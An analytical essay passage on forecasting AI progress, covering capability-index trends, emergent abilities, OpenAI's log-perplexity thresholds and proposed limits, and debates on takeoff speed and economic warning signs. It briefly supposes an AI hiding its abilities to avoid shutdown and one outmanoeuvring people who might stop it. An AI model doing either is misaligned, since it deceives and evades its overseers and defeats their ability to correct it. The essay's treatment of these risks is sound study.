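The new line has since predicted one model's score fairly closely. The analysts froze their data on 1 September 2026, and the latest record-setting model in it dated from 9 June. Their line projected a score of 165.3 for 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166. The match is less exact than it looks, because scores shift a little whenever the analysts re-estimate the index. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by about a point between the two editions. Still, extending the line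 by three months would have given a forecast accurate to within a few weeks of progress.

Three months is a short time, however, and the 90% range around the projection ran from 162 to 171, a gap equal to seven to eight months of progress at the current pace. The range also assumes that the line stays straight. On several of the measures, upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines did, and the exact growth rate remained uncertain in the April report. Curves that fit the past two years similarly well can give very different forecasts for the next two, and one of the eight, a hyperbola, goes to infinity at a finite date.

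Outsiders who follow the index closely also have to deal with revisions to its past scores. In an edition from the summer of 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. By September, Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. On 4 November the analysts changed the statistical model behind the index. The older trend line projected about 168 for the middle of that month, but a score from the new model may not be a fair test of that projection. These changes don't affect the broad trend, but they make it harder to say exactly when a new trend begins.

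### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasters can go beyond a trend line by talking to researchers, reading about new methods and adjusting for whatever the line leaves out. Their record so far is mixed, and there is little of it.

In the best-known early test, Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict in 2021 the best scores on several benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MATH and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, about a quarter of the actual score, and did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% by June 2022, and the actual score was 67.5%.

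The S-shaped curve explains a little of the forecasting error on MATH. A benchmark at 7% is approaching the steep part of its curve, where a small error about capability becomes a large error about the score. But the forecasters were still off by about three years, which is too much for the curve alone to explain. They underestimated progress on MATH but slightly overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate tampering.

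Long-range forecasts have moved a great deal. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey, led by Katja Grace, in which AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. A survey a year earlier had put it at 2060. The estimate for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between the same two surveys. Changing a question's wording alone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Individual forecasters may have had good reasons to update, but a date that moves by thirteen years between annual surveys is a poor basis for deciding when to begin an eighteen-month response.

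AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments) also underestimated the pace of AI progress in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect and that safety measures lag behind as a result.

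Forecasts of AI progress can also be too fast, so it would be a mistake to speed up every forecast. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI development. Early in 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantities it could measure had been roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted. That is a fairly good result for such an aggressive forecast, and the group deserves credit for making predictions that could be proven wrong. But a government that had planned around the scenario would have expected events too early.

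A government that acts on a premature warning may waste money and find it harder to persuade anyone to heed the next one. If it thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, it may do something far more dangerous, as Kreps feared.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell which forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Top models also often score near the maximum on a leading benchmark within two years of its release, which leaves little time to build up a forecasting record on it. Overall, forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it, but nobody yet knows how to correct for this reliably.

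### What a short forecast is worth

The useful version of the first premise is modest. When the trend holds, outsiders can predict the general level of AI a few months ahead, perhaps a year, with an error of several months. This lets a government estimate how the next generation of models will do on familiar tests, and investigate further when a model scores far above the trend.

Forecasts based on the current trend can leave too little time to respond if progress speeds up. Suppose a government expects a decisive capability in 30 months, on the current trend of 14 points a year, and needs 18 months to respond. It appears to have a year to spare. Then progress speeds up by as much as it did in 2024, from 14 points a year to 26, and the capability arrives after 16 months. Even if the government had started work on the first day, its response would be about two months late.

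Few governments would start on the first day if a forecast showed they had a year to spare. If this one waited until month 12, it would be only four months into an 18-month response when the capability arrived. It would be worse off for having relied on the smooth trend, which made delay seem safe.

At the new pace, a typical record-setting model would rise above the old 90% range about six months after the change. Analysts would then need several more models to distinguish a faster pace from a one-time jump. If they took 20 months to be sure of the change, as they did after April 2024, the capability would have arrived four months earlier. They might be sure sooner next time, since the index now exists and they know what to look for.

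Nobody can rule out another change of this kind. Globaia, summarising an assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026, reports an estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has about doubled. If that estimate is right and other labs follow, the straight-line trend since 2024 may already be out of date. A government using the trend should plan for the early end of the forecast range, and decide in advance how far above the trend a model must be before officials stop waiting for confirmation.

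## When steady improvement produces sudden abilities

Someone who correctly predicts that next year's best model will score 180 on the ECI still does not know what that model will be able to do. A government worried about cyberattacks wants to know when AI will be able to shut down a power grid without human help, and nobody can work out that date from an average of many benchmarks. If particular abilities arrive suddenly while the average rises smoothly, governments could forecast overall progress and still be surprised by the abilities that matter most to them.

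Researchers have argued since 2022, mostly over test scores, about whether abilities really arrive suddenly. The dispute became more practical in November 2026, when OpenAI published the number it uses to track its progress and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to it.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In arithmetic, one of their examples, small models got almost every problem wrong and somewhat bigger ones did hardly any better, but at a certain size models began to get many problems right. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many people took such results as evidence that nobody could forecast what larger models would do.

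Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. If a model must get every digit of a long answer right to earn any credit, it scores close to zero until its accuracy on each digit is very high. When researchers give partial credit for each digit, the same models' scores rise steadily.

This effect can be large for tasks with many steps. Suppose a single mistake ruins the task, and a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened on the other steps. The model then completes all n steps with probability pⁿ.

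| Accuracy on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

When accuracy on each step rises from 90% to 99%, the model goes from completing the 100-step task in about one in 38,000 attempts to completing it in more than one in three.

Defenders of continuity can cite this example because accuracy on each step improved gradually, and the jump in success on the whole task followed by simple multiplication. Critics can cite it too, because anyone who tested only the whole task would have seen almost nothing but failure and then, after per-step accuracy rose a few percentage points, regular success. Per-step accuracy gives warning only to people who know to track it and know how many steps the task takes.

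Forecasters can easily get the number of steps badly wrong. Suppose a model gets 10% of steps wrong today and its error rate halves every year. In just under four years, it will complete the 100-step task half the time. A forecaster who thought the task took 25 steps would expect this in just under two years, and one who thought it took 400 would expect it in just under six. If a government needs 18 months to respond, the low estimate would give it a false alarm, and the high estimate could mean it has not started responding when the ability arrives.

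Testing the whole task many times would help. In this example, someone who made 200 attempts each year would probably see no successes today, about one in a year and about 16 the year after. Those 16 successes would come almost two years before the model succeeded half the time, which is enough warning for our example government if it takes them seriously. But the government would have to test the right task, and few people will stage 200 attacks on a realistic copy of a power grid if they think AI has almost no chance of succeeding.

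Another approach is to measure the length of the tasks a model can do, as METR does. In the example, the longest task the model can complete half the time roughly doubles each year, from about 7 steps to 14 to 27. A forecaster can extend this steady curve, but would still have to guess how long the dangerous task is.

Real tasks are also less strict than this one, because a model can often notice a mistake and fix it. If a model gets 95% of steps right and a checking procedure catches and fixes four out of five of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 99%. It would then complete the 100-step task 37% of the time instead of 0.6%. A lab could add such a procedure in an afternoon without changing the model, and nobody tracking the model's original accuracy would have predicted the jump.

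### What a model's loss can predict

AI developers have a real counterpart to the accuracy on each step. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is

−(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the token that actually came next),

where the sum runs over all N tokens in a test text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, while a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Developers measure this on "held-out" text, which they have kept out of the training data. They use it mainly to judge pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

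Loss is fairly easy to forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports that Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025) predicted the loss on one dataset from the loss on another, for models trained with up to about twenty times as much computation as those used to fit the relationship. If each ability always appeared at a particular loss, forecasters would only have to find the loss for each ability.

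Something close to this is true under controlled conditions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of data. Results on other tests, plotted against loss, fell on a single curve for all the models. The tests included mathematics and programming problems on which the smaller models did little better than chance. The researchers measured the probability each model gave the right answer, rather than counting correct answers, and this probability improved predictably even while the models were still getting the problems wrong.

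That is the best evidence here for the continuity case, because it means researchers can sometimes detect an ability before a model can use it. But to measure the probability a model assigns to the right answer, they need to know that answer. They know it for a school mathematics problem, but not for an unsolved conjecture or a kind of cyberattack that nobody has invented.

The single curve also holds only under certain conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that loss corresponds to ability across model sizes and designs as long as the pretraining data stay the same. It also cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) calls the link between loss and performance surprisingly close but "far from absolute", and notes that some abilities still appear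 abruptly even when researchers score them in a smoother way.

Models with the same loss can have different abilities when their data differ. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compared openly available models and found that some with the same loss got different scores on MMLU and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. This is not very surprising, since the loss is an average that counts a comma as much as the one number a calculation depends on.

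After fine-tuning, or further training, a model with lower pretraining loss can even do worse than one with a higher loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examined five groups of small models fine-tuned on reasoning tasks. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better results, but three of the groups included exceptions.

Someone forecasting the strongest models has to work under the less favourable conditions, because labs change their data and their later training from one model to the next. Even with better data, forecasters would still have the problem of working out the loss at which an ability will appear. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained small models to recall a sequence from earlier in their input. Models of every size learned to resume the sequence at about the same loss, roughly 0.065, but they learned to continue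 it after the first item earlier in training, at a loss slightly above 0.1. The two abilities seem almost the same, and the researchers found both thresholds by training the models and observing when each ability appeared.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks loss is still the best guide to where AI is going. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), he divides AI development into pretraining, which creates a model with abilities that are hard to predict, and later training, which draws out the abilities developers want. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, but he expects loss to stay informative.

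He reported results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code. The middle column of the table below converts each log-perplexity into the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gave to the right next token. The conversion assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

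| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning in words |
| below 0.8 | over 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

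OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year. Pachocki writes that when it switched to a model at about 0.76, answers to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about began to appear one after another in a single chat thread. OpenAI had not released this model when it announced the first results. The model was only a few percentage points better than GPT-4 at predicting the next token, but small differences multiply here too, so it would give a typical 100-token stretch of the test code about three million times the probability that GPT-4 would.

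Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects more to appear at 0.68 to 0.70, but he writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen unevenly, even though it is useful for planning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A forecaster extending the slower line from GPT-4 would have expected a model with a loss of 0.76 around the start of 2030, but OpenAI had one by November 2026.

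At the newer pace, a lab that had just released a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months and 0.68 in about six. At the older pace, it would have taken two and a half to four years. Anyone relying on Pachocki's window for warning would therefore need to know which pace will continue, but only a handful of models have appeared since the change. Pachocki attributes the speed-up mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI's own contributions.

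### How much the figures can bear

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the reactions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), including Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale.

This seems right, and it makes AI different from his own example of the nuclear reactor. The physicists in Chicago also watched a number improve gradually, but they could use a theory to predict where the threshold was. AI researchers have no such theory, so they find each threshold by crossing it.

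Zvi is more favourable to the measure, which he calls highly useful, but he doubts that it explains as much as Pachocki suggests. OpenAI's models have improved in nearly every respect over time, so even if the mathematical results arrived with a model that had a lower loss, that does not show how much of the improvement was due to the lower loss.

The period between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 supports that doubt. Zvi points out that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed in those almost three years. Over the same period, the ECI rose by about 29 points from GPT-4 to the Pro version of GPT-5.2. Most of that gain came from later training and from reasoning models. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness in his measure, since step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their log-perplexity.

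The two measures even show progress speeding up at different times. The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, while log-perplexity hardly moved until early 2026 and then fell steeply. An outsider with both charts would have to know which kind of progress mattered for the ability in question.

Pachocki could answer that the plateau fits his account. He writes that GPT-4 could already reason productively in words, and that this led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. On that view, pretraining created the ability in GPT-4, and later training took another 18 months to turn it into o1-preview. This would be encouraging for anyone who wants warning, because the loss fell well before the useful ability appeared. But people outside OpenAI had access to GPT-4 for those 18 months and could not easily have predicted what further training would get out of it, and the same may be true of the models they have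 now.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but thinks it possible, partly because OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI switched tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

Changing the tokenizer can substantially change a model's average loss even if its predictions are equally good. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a passage into 100 tokens, and a model has an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 91. A second tokenizer cuts the same passage into 90 longer tokens. A model that predicts the passage equally well still has a total loss of 91, but its average is now 1.01. That difference is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If OpenAI didn't correct for a tokenizer change,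 the chart may be missing some real progress after GPT-4. This would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem, and the worse problem that labs train on different data. A model trained on more code will look better on a test made of code. Pachocki acknowledges that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what OpenAI trained them on.

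Microsoft has shown that labs can compare base models when a rival cooperates. According to Zvi, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use the test. Suleyman suggested that labs in general might instead report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes so that the choice of tokenizer doesn't affect the units. Labs would also need a test set that everyone could use and nobody had trained on.

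Finally, nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some of what programmers write is arbitrary, such as the name of a variable, and no model could predict it perfectly. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test is 0.6, then going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same step removes about an eighth. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum. If so, a slowdown in the loss curve would be falsely reassuring.

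### Setting a limit without a forecast

A measure that is too crude for forecasting can still be good enough to base an agreement on. Pachocki proposes that the companies building the strongest models commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not go past the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He also wants the companies to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them.

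This answers Yudkowsky's complaint but doesn't refute it. Labs could agree to stop at 0.70 without knowing what lies beyond it, because the record since GPT-3.5 is enough reason to think surprises are likely there.

A limit would also give governments more time to prepare. At the 2026 pace, log-perplexity falls by about 0.23 in 18 months, as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76. A government that needed 18 months' notice of whatever happens at 0.70 would have had to start work when models were at about 0.93, a worse score than GPT-4's, and no government could have known to do that. If the labs stop at an agreed value, however, the dangerous ability does not arrive while the government is still preparing, and the government can take as long as it needs.

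The limit is then useful only if it holds and covers the way the next ability arises. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score, agreed in 2023, might have allowed OpenAI to build everything up to GPT-5.2, including the reasoning models. Labs close to a limit would also have a motive to put more effort into later training, or to move some of their pretraining work to a stage that the measurement misses. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal are therefore probably as important as the perplexity. Tests of what finished models can do would catch some of the abilities that come from later training, if someone has thought of the right test.

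Zvi thinks labs should publish their scores even before anyone can compare them across labs, because the rate at which each company's own models improve matters most at first. Those scores would be enough to reveal another change of pace like the one in February 2026, but not to set a common limit, since 0.70 at one lab could correspond to 0.65 or 0.80 at another. Pachocki has not named a first limit or a date for one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's chart also includes an internal model with a lower score than GPT-6.2, so negotiators would have less room above 0.70 than the released models suggest.

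## Whether the economy would speed up years ahead

The second premise of the continuity case is that the economy will begin to grow several times faster than usual years before anyone gains a decisive advantage. Few people follow benchmarks or log-perplexity, but almost everyone would notice growth that fast. If the premise holds, even a government that ignored every technical measure would get a warning.

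### Christiano's argument

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano reaches this conclusion in four steps.

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build one that is merely very powerful.
2. The weaker AI will already be worth a great deal, so people will pay for it and use it widely.
3. Widespread use will raise economic output. If the strongest AI could make the world economy grow by 100% in a year, the weaker AI might make it grow by 50%.
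4. The gap between the two will probably be years, rather than months or decades.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that world output currently doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year. Christiano expects the world to go through a period like that before annual growth reaches 100%, and by the same reasoning he expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

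The amount of warning depends mostly on the fourth step. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano imagines the point at which AI contributes about as much to some field as people do. What happens next depends on how long AI then takes to double in usefulness. He thinks this will take something like a year rather than weeks, because he sees no reason for progress to change pace suddenly. Yudkowsky objects, as he did with the nuclear reactor, that the weaker AI might come five days before the stronger one instead of five years.

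He also doubts the second step. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that chimpanzees are an awkward case for the gradual view. By Yudkowsky's reckoning, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain "technology" that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. About seven million years of evolution separate humans from chimpanzees, out of roughly 500 million years of animal history. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 would be about one year. If AI developed like that, it would be too weak to affect economic growth until about a year before it transformed the world.

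Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science or invent tools, while AI companies constantly look for anything that makes their products more useful. Yudkowsky thinks the example still shows that a small change in the design of an intelligence can add many abilities at once. Christiano's answer is weaker if the change comes from a new approach, as it did when aeroplanes overtook the Atlantic liners.

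### How unusual a sudden doubling would be

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for cases in which world output had failed Christiano's test. Using estimates of output going back more than ten thousand years, it checked whether each doubling came after an earlier one that took at most four times as long.

They found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no sign that it had previously doubled in 24,000 years or less. At the growth rate just before that period, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

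The Industrial Revolution passes the test easily. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, after which growth slowed. The largest drop between consecutive doublings was threefold, from 600 years to 200. A jump from today's doubling time of 25 years straight to one year would be far outside this pattern.

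The two exceptions matter despite their age because they coincide with the spread of farming, and people often compare AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. However, nobody measured output in 4000 BC, and the estimates are thousands of years apart, so they could easily miss a faster doubling.

A bigger problem is that people did nearly all the thinking throughout this history. The number of AI systems might triple in a year, which is faster than the human population can grow.

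### A model with two kinds of output

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses a simple model to show how steady progress in AI could still surprise economists. The model divides the economy into AI output and all other output. If the AI part starts very small, it can grow rapidly for years before it makes much difference to the total.

Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year.

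| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 104 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Growth of 2.5% in year 1 would look ordinary. Growth of 7% in year 2 would exceed any rate in Christiano's list, since the fastest doubling there, over the 15 years ending in 1975, took less than 5% a year. Economists would therefore see abnormal growth about three years before output finished its first one-year doubling.

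Threefold growth is close to the boundary between a slow takeoff and a fast one. Let *a* be AI output divided by human output, and suppose AI output grows by a factor of *g* each year. The total doubles over the next year when

(1 + *ga*) ÷ (1 + *a*) = 2, which gives *a* = 1 ÷ (*g* − 2).

If AI output triples each year while human output stays at 100, the economy's first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do. In the four years before that, total output grows from 101 to 200, just short of doubling, so even a little growth in human output would be enough to pass Christiano's test. If AI output grows much faster than threefold a year, the one-year doubling begins while AI is still a small part of the economy, and no four-year doubling comes first.

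The warning becomes much shorter if AI output grows tenfold each year. If the rest of the economy stayed at 100 while AI output went from 0.125 to 1.25, 12.5 and 125 in successive years, total output would grow by about 1%, 11% and 100%. Only one year of unusual growth would come before the year in which the economy doubled.

To compare this with the earlier examples, suppose a government's warning comes when AI alone has added 5% to output over the past twelve months, and a decisive advantage arrives when output completes its first one-year doubling. With threefold growth, the government has about 40 months between the two. With tenfold growth it has about 16, two fewer than our example government needs, and delays in official statistics would reduce that further.

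The model assumes that AI adds to what people produce. A reply under the post, evidently by Christiano, gives several reasons to expect growth to show up earlier. One is that people and AI may complement each other, producing more together than the sum of what they could produce separately. An AI that can do only short tasks may be nearly useless alone but make a programmer 10% more productive, so it would raise output long before it could do the whole job. He gives this kind of complementarity perhaps a 30% chance of being enough by itself to make takeoff clearly slow. Another reason is that computers and large experiments take time and money, so doubling the supply of AI researchers would not double the pace of research.

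Another commenter thinks complementarity between AI and human workers will be too low to matter, because of Amdahl's law: the slower parts of a process limit how much you gain by speeding up the rest. If an AI works a hundred times faster than a person, a company that keeps a person in the process loses most of the benefit. It might wait until AI can do the whole job, and the gains would come later and more suddenly.

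Christiano also mentions forces that would make takeoff faster. For example, AI companies might use much of their AI for research. He had raised his chance of a fast takeoff from about 30% to between 40% and 50%, although most of that was for cases close to the boundary. He put less than 10% on the kind of sudden leap that Yudkowsky's side describes. Still, by his own estimate, world output may be almost as likely to fail the test as to pass it, which makes the second premise much less secure than his original essay might suggest.

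### Power before growth

In the model, the length of the warning depends heavily on when the decisive advantage is assumed to arrive. If it came when AI produced only a tenth as much as people did, threefold growth would give the government about three months of warning instead of 40, even though AI would be progressing at the same speed.

Kokotajlo, who was also the corresponding author of AI Impacts' study of doublings, thinks something like this is quite likely. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but they might require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time. He thinks anyone who expects them to arrive together should explain why.

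Cost is one reason the economy might not speed up years before decisive AI arrives. An AI has to be cheaper than ordinary workers to replace them, but one that advises a political faction could be worth using even at a million dollars a day. Speeding up the whole economy also requires designing products, building factories and competing with established companies, which could take years. Taking power might be quicker, as Kokotajlo suggests by pointing out that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

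In one of his scenarios, the economy passes Christiano's test, but too late to serve as a warning. A government takes over the country's main computing centres and works with a leading technology company to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is far too expensive to transform the economy, but it is clever enough to outmanoeuvre the people who might have stopped it. World output later doubles over four years, before it first doubles within one. An economist would call this a slow takeoff, even though the decisive events happened before growth sped up.

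Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not really begin to accelerate until around 1850. A commenter objected that Europe was already growing unusually fast. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, while the world's population had grown by less than 0.1% a year for most of history. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example.

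He may have conceded too much. In the same commenter's figures, Spain's population grew by 0.11% a year before 1500 and 0.13% a year afterwards, though Spain conquered more of the Americas than anyone else in the later period. Population is a crude substitute for output, but its growth rate barely changed as Spain became more powerful.

The two also discussed how long an acceleration might go unrecognised. In their modern version of the story, American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven. Kokotajlo suggests that respectable economists could still attribute the acceleration to catch-up growth and noise until about the fifth year of the second doubling. Growth during that doubling would average about 10% a year, so the evidence would be widely reported for years before people agreed on what it meant.

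### Slow adoption and private uses

Yudkowsky expects almost no warning from growth figures. In his main scenario, the world economy keeps growing by about 5% a year until AI kills everyone. He thinks regulation and slow adoption limit growth much more than a shortage of intelligence does. During Covid, scientists could design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time was spent getting permission to sell it. An AI that translated perfectly would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. A self-driving car might be technically ready but still unapproved when the world ended.

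Yudkowsky thinks that obstacles often stop moderately clever inventions, but that a sufficiently powerful AI could get around them altogether. Suppose these obstacles keep AI's contribution to output two years behind what the technology could do, but don't delay the decisive advantage. With threefold growth, the government's warning would fall from 40 months to 16, about the same as with tenfold growth and no delay.

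An AI with its own aims might add to the delay by hiding its abilities. If it expected people to switch it off once they knew how capable it was, it would have a reason to seem weaker and contribute less for a time.

Christiano accepts that some places will refuse to build things, but he finds it hard to believe that the whole world will. His list of what AI could improve includes factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, power lines and the contents of data centres. These are large industries, and few of them face an approval process like the one for vaccines. His argument works well for goods that one country can make while another hesitates, but less well for housing or medical care, which people mostly buy where they live.

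Even without regulation, AI's owners may have better uses for it than making goods. Christiano notes that a large share of AI might work on AI research, whereas only a small minority of people do. AI equivalent to a few million workers could therefore begin to speed up AI research (the research feedback loop). In a world with several billion workers, that much AI might directly raise output by only about a tenth of one percent, which is too little to detect in economic statistics.

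Kokotajlo adds the possibility of a cold war in which the great powers keep their best AI to themselves. GDP would only weakly reflect military use, because national accounts value a government's weapons at roughly what they cost, regardless of their power. A cyberweapon that could disable a rival's infrastructure might add no more to GDP than was spent on the salaries and computers used to build it.

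### Money that moves before output

One reply is that outsiders can watch AI companies' share prices and revenue instead of waiting for GDP growth to speed up. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and a company's revenue can multiply long before it matters to the world economy. Kokotajlo himself considers the share prices of AI companies a significantly better measure than world output, though still not a great one.

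In the 2021 debate, Christiano said he expected hundreds of billions of dollars in spending on automating AI research, rapid expansion of chip manufacturing, soaring valuations for AI companies, and eventually revenues in the trillions. He said Google and its peers might grow from a few percent of the American economy to between 10% and 20%. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe, but admitted that this might come too late to help.

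Yudkowsky pointed out that the prices of Tesla shares and Bitcoin had shot up without much effect on housing or steel production. Asset prices can boom because investors are excited, even if the investors are wrong. As warnings, financial signals come earlier than changes in output but produce more false alarms. They are also unlikely to reveal which company is close to a dangerous ability, since investors may know no more about its unreleased models than anyone else.

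Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers are paying for something that already works. In his reply about the two-part economy, Christiano wrote that the eventual size of AI revenue was probably the biggest question. He thought a slow takeoff very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI became transformative. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

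### The figures in late 2026

AI revenue is at or near the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026 (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Reuters reported that same month, citing a single unnamed source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

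Together, these two companies were taking in a little over $100 billion a year, or about a thousandth of world output. In the model, that is an AI output of 0.1 against a human output of 100. If AI output tripled every year, AI alone would add 5 percentage points to annual growth after about four years. If it grew tenfold every year, that would take less than two years. These are illustrations rather than forecasts, since revenue is a poor measure of output. As Yudkowsky observed, competition can keep a company's earnings far below the value of what it makes.

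Adoption has grown more slowly. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to about 22% in the eight months to July, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026). At that rate, half of firms would be using AI in four to five years. Revenue has grown much faster than the number of users, so existing customers are probably spending more.

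US output has been growing quickly, but it is hard to see an AI takeoff in it. The government first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.4%, then revised this to 4.3% in November (Revell, 2026, *US economy grew at a solid pace in third quarter*). Even at the higher rate, output would take more than 16 years to double. That rate may well not last, since growth fell from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.2% by the end of that year (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

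AI contributed to the latest growth figure, mostly through companies' spending on it. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that business investment, excluding housing, rose at an annual rate of 12.7%, and investment in information-processing equipment rose at 37.4%. In *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, Rainey (2026) notes that imports of computer chips and other AI-related goods also surged, which reduced the net contribution to growth. Consumer spending rose at a 3.8% rate, so AI was not the only cause.

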